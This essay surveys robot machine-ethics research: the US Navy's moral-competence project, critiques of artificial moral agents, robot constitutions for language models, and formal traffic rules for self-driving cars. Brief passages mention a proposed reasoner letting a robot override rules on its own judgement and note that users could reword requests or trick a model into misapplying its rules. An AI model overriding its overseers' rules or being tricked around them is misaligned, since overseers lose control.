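The largest coordinated effort began in 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research funded a project called Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots. Tucker (2014) reported funding of $7.5 million over five years, shared by Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Yale and Georgetown. An equal split would have given each university $300,000 a year, enough to pay a few researchers but hardly enough to develop a commercial robot.

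Scheutz led the project, with Bringsjord and Malle as co-investigators. Malle told Brown University (2014) that his laboratory would first study moral competence in people, including their moral vocabulary and how they blame each other, and later test the finished robot with people. The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer took on the higher-level reasoning, and Scheutz's laboratory supplied DIARC. The Navy's programme officer was Paul Bello, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014). Bello had helped write the 2006 method for proving that a robot's actions are permissible, and he later co-wrote the definition of a norm with Malle and Scheutz.

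Tufts University lists about 50 works on the project's website, a few older than the grant. Some cover Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, the robots that refuse commands, and the format that attaches intervals of evidence to learned norms. Many of the others concern people's reactions to robots. One paper on the different moral norms people apply to humans and robots won a best-paper award at a 2015 conference on human-robot interaction. Others deal with touch, turn-taking in conversation, or learning from spoken instructions. Scheutz is an author of all but four of the works. However, his laboratory runs the website, so the list probably understates what the other universities produced.

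The project produced much research and some of the field's best-known systems. It is less clear whether it reached its final goal, a set of demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically while conditions change and goals conflict. Malle also wanted to find out whether people would leave their loved ones in such a robot's care. None of the listed titles mentions such a trial in a home or hospital. In 2020, a year after the project's five years ended, Malle and colleagues still described putting a physical robot to work as the last stage of a planned method.

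### A few groups and their funders

Military funding extends beyond this project and the Army's support for Arkin's governor. The Navy's office and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, helped to fund Malle and colleagues' work in 2020, together with the civilian National Science Foundation. The US Air Force's research office supported *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about norms. Armasuisse, a Swiss defence agency, partly funded the 2020 survey. The work on SLEEC rules by Troquard and colleagues is one exception, with support from Italian public research programmes.

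Tolmeijer and colleagues describe machine ethics as independent clusters whose members confirm each other's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. The three they identify are norms among software agents, logical versions of ethical theories, and machine learning. The split between deontic logic and robots in their own count fits this description.

The 19 systems show this concentration, at least in the early years. Of the 12 from before 2020, all but HERA came from four circles of researchers: Arkin's group, Bringsjord's group, Scheutz and his colleagues, and the British researchers around Dennis, Fisher and Winfield. The table doesn't show every link between researchers. Dennis also co-wrote the 2024 review of learning agents, and Robophilosophy announced a November 2024 workshop, "Formal Ethical Agents and Robots", at her university, Manchester.

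None of the seven systems since 2020 came from those four groups. More people now work on the problem, but mostly in simulation. Only Pepper and RoboGuard's wheeled robot moved through a physical building or yard.

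## Why so few have been built

Researchers who build norm systems have explained at length why the work is difficult, but they have written much less about why so few others attempt it, so most explanations are inferences. A good explanation should account for the small number of systems, the fields in which researchers built them, how they tested them, and what happened after language and vision models removed some of the old obstacles.

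### The labour of writing norms

Malle argued in 2015 that human norms are too subtle and context-dependent for designers to program into a robot in advance. Amanda Sharkey reports this view in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), a review of attempts to make robots behave ethically. Bringsjord and colleagues were more optimistic, but they still expected a hospital robot's code to classify each relevant medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

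Even a written rule may need a great deal of work before a program can apply it. Amanda Sharkey cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who criticised Arkin's reliance on rules of engagement. One rule for Kosovo allowed soldiers to open fire on a person "about to commit an act which endangers life" if they could not prevent the act in any other way. A soldier can understand this at once, but a program would need conditions for determining what the person intends and what other ways of stopping him exist.

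Maintenance may take more work than drafting. A code of 200 norms contains 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and the next norm adds 200 more. A solver can search the pairs for conflicts, but the overseers have to decide which norm should take priority in each one, and check again whenever the ward changes its procedures.

If this labour holds the field back, we would expect researchers to build small codes and borrow from existing rules, and they have done both. Their hand-written codes have about eight norms at most, and several come from the laws of war, traffic law or medical ethics. The labour explains less well why working robots lack even small codes, since a team could write ten norms for a meal-delivery robot in a few days.

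Language models have made norms much easier to draft, but people still have to check the formulas and decide which norm takes priority when two conflict. Only one of the seven main systems since 2020, RoboGuard, uses a language model to write norms, although new methods take a few years to spread.

### Recognising the context

Malle and colleagues thought in 2019 that machines could not yet recognise contexts well enough. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect researchers to test their systems where perception is easy or unnecessary, and the evidence closely matches this. Most of the machines in the 2020 survey needed a person to encode at least part of their input, and many later systems ran in games or grid worlds. Waldner and colleagues' simulated arm broke its laws far more often when it had to estimate the cube's position from images than when it had the true position.

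Amanda Sharkey explains that giving ethical verdicts is harder for robots than for other software, because a medical advice program receives its facts offline, while a robot in a classroom has to work out from its sensors what people are doing and what it means to them. The Andersons started with the advice program for patients who refuse treatment and later put a related program, EthEl, on a Nao robot. EthEl decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal to an overseer. Sharkey counts the use of a real robot as a strength, but finds the scope of such systems disappointingly limited.

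Vision-language models have reduced this obstacle too, but recognition errors still matter more for a norm system than for most robots on sale. A robot vacuum has to detect chair legs, but it doesn't have to determine whether somebody has consented, as a norm system might.

### Slow reasoning and competing logics

Bringsjord and colleagues named speed as a problem in 2006, but it is now a weak explanation when a robot's code is small. Legal reasoning added almost no delay for the simulated arm. Much of the improvement seems to come from simpler logics rather than faster provers, because defeasible deontic logic already had a fast method in 2012. If speed had been the decisive obstacle, we would expect researchers to have moved these fast logics onto robots soon afterwards, but they mostly used them in games and simulations. Speed still matters for richer languages, such as the Rensselaer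 group's calculus, and for planners that must weigh many norms.

The field also lacks an agreed logic. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had a solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Without one, each group has to choose its own format, and the 19 main systems use more than a dozen. A hospital that wrote its code for one system would have to translate it again to use it in another.

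The lack of a shared logic is a better explanation for why the work does not accumulate than for why so few groups start, because every group that wanted to build a system picked a logic. Language models can now translate between notations, but they cannot determine what a translation has to preserve. For example, a chain of fallback duties has no direct equivalent in ordinary temporal logic, so somebody has to decide how the robot should treat a late payment or a late report.

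### Jobs that safety engineering can handle

A simpler explanation is that most robots do not need norms. This is an inference from a moral argument in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, by the philosophers van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018). They use "artificial moral agents" to mean robots whose moral reasoning needs no direct human input and goes beyond safety and security. They point out that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting where the machines are used. For example, lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and people do not use chainsaws in nurseries.

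They also show that a machine can work on matters of life and death without making the moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that monitors emergency calls and estimates the likelihood that the caller is having a heart attack. It passes its estimate to the operator, who decides what to do.

Sales data fit this explanation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite figures from the International Federation of Robotics showing that sales of professional service robots rose by 25 per cent in 2015, to 41,060 units. Buyers were evidently willing to buy robots that lacked moral reasoning. Some hospitals use delivery robots that enforce much of the medication rule without representing it, by carrying medicines in a locked drawer that opens only for staff with the right code.

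Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is not always enough. They describe three kinds of case, all of which can arise for a care robot:

- **Inaction allows harm.** The robot never bumps into anyone, but it drives past a patient who has fallen.
- **One person's safety competes with another's.** Two patients need help at the same moment.
- **Safety conflicts with another value.** A competent patient refuses her tablet, and the safest course would be to insist.

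They add that a robot needs moral reasoning in these cases only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. This condition excludes many of the places where service robots work today, such as hospitals, where a nurse is usually within reach. It also implies that demand will come from homes without staff and from vehicles that have to react within a second. Research has in fact concentrated on care, war and driving.

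Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on emergencies in which a self-driving car must hit somebody. A patient refusing a tablet is a better example because it may happen every evening, whereas such emergencies are rare.

### What safety standards and laws require

Safety standards for robots follow the same approach as those for other machinery. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery, designers identify hazards, estimate the risks, and reduce them in a fixed order. They first change the design, then add guards or other protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots in factories.

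ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, treats a wrong autonomous decision as one more hazard whose risk the manufacturer must keep acceptable. The manufacturer may do this by using better sensors or restricting what the robot does. The standard does not require the robot to derive its decisions from norms.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, goes slightly further. It requires manufacturers to ensure that machines with self-evolving behaviour do not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Where relevant, these machines must also communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. A norm system could supply that explanation, but so could a display with a few fixed messages. British Standard 8611, a 2016 guide to ethical robot design, covers hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. It leaves the assessment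 of these hazards to designers and does not call for robots that can do it.

These rules probably discourage norm systems. Adding one does not make approval easier, and it gives the manufacturer another component whose failures it must consider. This is an inference, and the builders of norm systems have not stressed it as a reason. If it is correct, formal norms will be more common wherever the law requires a machine to follow rules of conduct, which could be checked by looking at self-driving cars.

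### Small, separate groups

Reviewers of the field have complained that research teams rarely test their systems in each other's settings. Without a shared benchmark, newcomers cannot show that a new method improves on an old one, which makes the subject less attractive to them. But the lack of a benchmark could instead be a result of the field's small size, because so few groups have little reason to build one.

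The isolation that Tolmeijer and colleagues describe would explain why so few people combine deontic logic with robots. The US Navy's project on moral competence was close to an experiment in ending that isolation, since it paid logicians, psychologists and roboticists to work together. It produced much research but no robot known to be in regular use, so bringing the communities together does not seem to be enough to get norm systems used.

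Disagreement about ethics is a more popular explanation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins report the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's argument that universal agreement on an ethical theory is impossible, so trying to program one is moot. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree on much more than this suggests. The laws of war and the principles of medical ethics have broad, though not universal, support, and people make decisions every day without waiting for philosophers to agree. Bringsjord and colleagues would even let the overseers combine different theories for different tasks.

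Even norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as knocking before entering a bedroom or keeping quiet at night, are not in regular use in any of the 19 main systems. This suggests that disagreement over norms is not the main obstacle.

### Amanda Sharkey's case for restricting robots

Some critics think robots should not be given the roles for which norm systems would be useful. Amanda Sharkey argues that moral competence matters in situations with some ambiguity, where no single answer is correct and a good decision requires understanding the people involved. A robot that looks after children has to decide when to praise them and when to stop them. Even a robot bartender may have to decide when to refuse someone another drink. Sharkey finds no robot that comes close to this competence, and little evidence that one soon will. She thinks the responsible course is to identify such roles and keep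 robots out of them.

She acknowledges that trying to program ethics may help us understand it better. But she rejects the suggestion, which she attributes to the philosopher Wendell Wallach, that engineers should find the limits of artificial moral agents by testing them. She argues that we don't need to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to know that it is a bad idea.

Responsibility is a large part of Sharkey's argument. She follows the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who uses the example of a landmine. The people who built and laid it may be far away when it explodes, but they are still responsible, and they would be even if rules determined whether the mine went off. Sharkey worries that words such as "ethical" and "humane" make people forget this. She would describe Winfield's experiments as work on safety, the Andersons' systems as patient reminders, and Arkin's governor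 as a military situation advisor.

The best reply to Sharkey is that a formal norm system does not have to make the decisions she wants to reserve for people. The medication rule has a supervisor, not the robot, judge whether a painkiller is appropriate. A robot that delivers meals could have the same rule, so that it refuses when a patient asks it to fetch a tablet. Norms can enforce the restrictions Sharkey recommends in this way. Her objection is much stronger against systems that let a robot override a rule on its own judgement, as the moral reasoner proposed for DIARC could.

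She also reports that the computer scientist Keith Miller and colleagues define ethical decision-making so that a machine must be able to reprogram itself to do better in future. By that definition, a robot whose code only the overseers can change never makes an ethical decision, though a hospital would probably see that restriction as an advantage.

### The critique of artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins review the reasons researchers give for building such machines, including inevitability, the prevention of harm, complexity and public trust. Some researchers argue that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to predict, so the robots need moral competence of their own. Others argue that moral competence would make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider it inconsistent to call a robot unpredictable and also expect the public to trust it.

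This objection is fair when applied to moral competence that nobody can inspect. It has less force against a formal norm system, which adds a predictable part to a robot whose other parts may be hard to predict. A filter with the medication rule stops the robot from giving an unauthorised tablet, however the controller came to propose it, as long as the filter's information is correct.

Another reason given for building moral robots is that they could refuse to let people misuse them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with the example of a woman who has been drinking with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but a breathalyser prevents it from starting. They ask how anyone should program such a device. However, the breathalyser is the kind of safety feature they recommend elsewhere. It compares a reading with a threshold and cannot represent an exception. A defeasible rule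 could allow her to drive if her life is in danger. But such a system would depend heavily on its inputs, because the car would have to recognise the danger and a drunk driver in no danger could claim the exception too.

Critics also worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills that people no longer practise. Formosa and Ryan agree that this calls for caution if people hand over much of their moral work to machines, especially in caregiving, but point out that it is not a reason to reject every use of them.

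Part of the dispute is about definitions. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists that includes Winfield, replied to the critique. They count a machine as an artificial moral agent even if its designers built it only to avoid unethical consequences. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call that machine a safe robot and have no objection to it.

The critique ends with a call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though research could continue. This call is unlikely to explain why so few systems have been built, because most of those in the 2020 survey are older than the critique, and none of the 19 main systems is known to have been close to being sold.

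### Seven troubles with norms

A robot that follows social norms perfectly may still behave badly if the norms are bad, unpopular or out of date. Philosophers began to apply this criticism to robots systematically only in the 2020s. The criticism covers seven problems, and some of the replies to them are stronger than others.

| Trouble | Example | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards one group's norms | A receptionist robot asks every visitor to uncover their face, including a woman who wears a veil for religious reasons | Overseers can read an explicit rule and add an exception before the robot starts work |
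| Paternalism | A robot ignores commands that contain swear words | The code can cover the robot's conduct and leave the users' conduct to them |
| Tyranny of the majority | 51 per cent of users choose a norm that the other 49 per cent reject | The overseers can protect some interests from any vote and treat a close vote as a reason to ask |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Students dislike heavy drinking but join in because each believes that the others approve | Researchers can ask people privately what they want, and separately what they think others demand |
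| Paths of least resistance | Staff who support equality still give the robot that issues orders a man's voice | The overseers can compare the code with the organisation's stated commitments |
| Outdated norms | People stopped shaking hands within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic | Overseers can delete an explicit norm in minutes, provided that somebody notices the change |
| New norms caused by robots | People who give curt commands to voice assistants may start to speak curtly to each other | The overseers can watch for such effects, but no list of norms for the robot can rule them out |

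Most of these problems arise when designers collect norms by watching or questioning people. Malle and colleagues' Starting Norm Base would be vulnerable to several of them, because people might report a norm that they privately dislike. A hospital's medication rule is less vulnerable, since somebody adopted it on purpose and can explain why. The change in people's own behaviour is the hardest problem to solve, but it affects every social robot, including those without explicit norms.

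These criticisms came too late to explain why researchers built so few systems before 2020. They are better reasons to choose and revise norms carefully than to leave robots without any.

### Learned behaviour and robot constitutions

Researchers who doubt that anyone can write down enough norms have tried to have machines learn them. Amanda Sharkey describes an early example from 2015, in which Riedl and Harrison trained a simulated agent to obtain a drug and take it home. They collected stories about such a trip from people online, and a program combined the stories into a diagram of acceptable sequences of events. The agent received a reward for each step that followed the diagram and a punishment for each step that did not. It learned to obtain the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. The method required a good deal of human preparation for a single scenario, and the resulting policy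 contained no rule against theft that anyone could inspect.

A more recent approach gives a language model rules in ordinary English. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which language and vision models proposed tasks for robots in office buildings. The language model's prompt included a "robot constitution", a set of rules for rejecting tasks. Some of the rules resemble Asimov's laws, while others exclude tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google DeepMind reported 77,000 trials over seven months, with up to 20 robots working at once.

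This is far more experience on physical robots than any formal norm system has had. But Google DeepMind did not rely on the constitution for safety. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too high, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight. The rules about people and sharp objects also kept the robots away from most situations where norms would conflict.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). It tests whether a model recognises undesirable actions and situations, which they generated from sources such as real images and hospital injury reports. They also had a model write constitutions from such data and amend the rules to add nuance, much as a SLEEC team adds an "unless". Agreement with human judgements reached 84.3 per cent with a generated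 constitution, higher than with a human-written constitution or none. Google DeepMind released an expanded version in September 2025, with video and new types of question.

In the best case, the model still disagreed with people on nearly one item in six. The benchmark contains many more dangerous situations than an ordinary day, so a robot would not necessarily misbehave in one of every six actions. A more basic limit is that rules in English lack the guarantees of a formal system. Nobody can prove that a model will apply a rule the same way when a user rewords a request or tries to trick it.

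Constitutions may well explain why few new groups have started building formal systems since 2020, though not why such systems were rare before then, when the language models that make constitutions practical did not exist. A robotics team that already uses a language model can add a page of English rules in an afternoon, whereas a formal system requires declared symbols, a reasoner, and someone who understands the logic. RoboGuard uses both English rules and formulas, which suggests that the two approaches can work together.

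### Traffic law as a test

Self-driving cars help to separate these explanations, because several of the obstacles that affect care robots hardly exist on the road.

| Explanation | Does the obstacle exist for self-driving cars? |
|---|---|
| Writing norms takes too much labour | Much less, because legislators have written the rules and courts have interpreted many of them |
| Nobody agrees whose ethics to encode | Hardly, because the same law applies to every driver |
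| Safety engineering is enough | No, because a car that hits nobody can still run a red light |
| The law requires only risk reduction | No, at least in Germany and Britain |
| The researchers are few and isolated | No, because large companies can hire the specialists they need |
| Recognition of context is unreliable | Yes, although the cars have much better sensors than most robots |
| Learned controllers are an easier alternative | Yes |

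Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car to be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. If the car cannot avoid all harm, it must put human life above other interests. If it endangers lives either way, it must not choose between people by their personal characteristics. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel safely and legally, and makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives.

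Formal norms are more common in cars than in care robots, as we would expect if labour, disagreement and a lack of legal demand were important causes of their rarity. Mobileye, Intel's car-technology company, developed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues came from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. University groups have also formalised motorway rules and parts of the Highway Code. Companies that make care robots seem to have made no comparable effort.

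No company is known to carry passengers in a car that chooses its actions by working out its obligations from a stored set of rules. German and British law require the car to drive lawfully but let the manufacturer decide how. Engineers who know the rules in advance can turn many of them into limits on speed and distance and then test the car, which is cheaper than installing a reasoner. Explicit norms let overseers change a rule without rebuilding the robot, but this matters less to a company that regularly updates the software of its whole fleet.

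Clear rules do not guarantee compliance either. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of its driverless cars after some of them had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody disputes this rule, and an engineer could write it in one line, so neither the labour of writing rules nor moral disagreement can explain the failure. More likely, the cars did not recognise the situation correctly or their controllers gave the rule too little weight. A log of how each car interpreted the situation and which rule it applied would let investigators tell these causes apart. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send manufacturers a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives companies there a reason to keep such a log.
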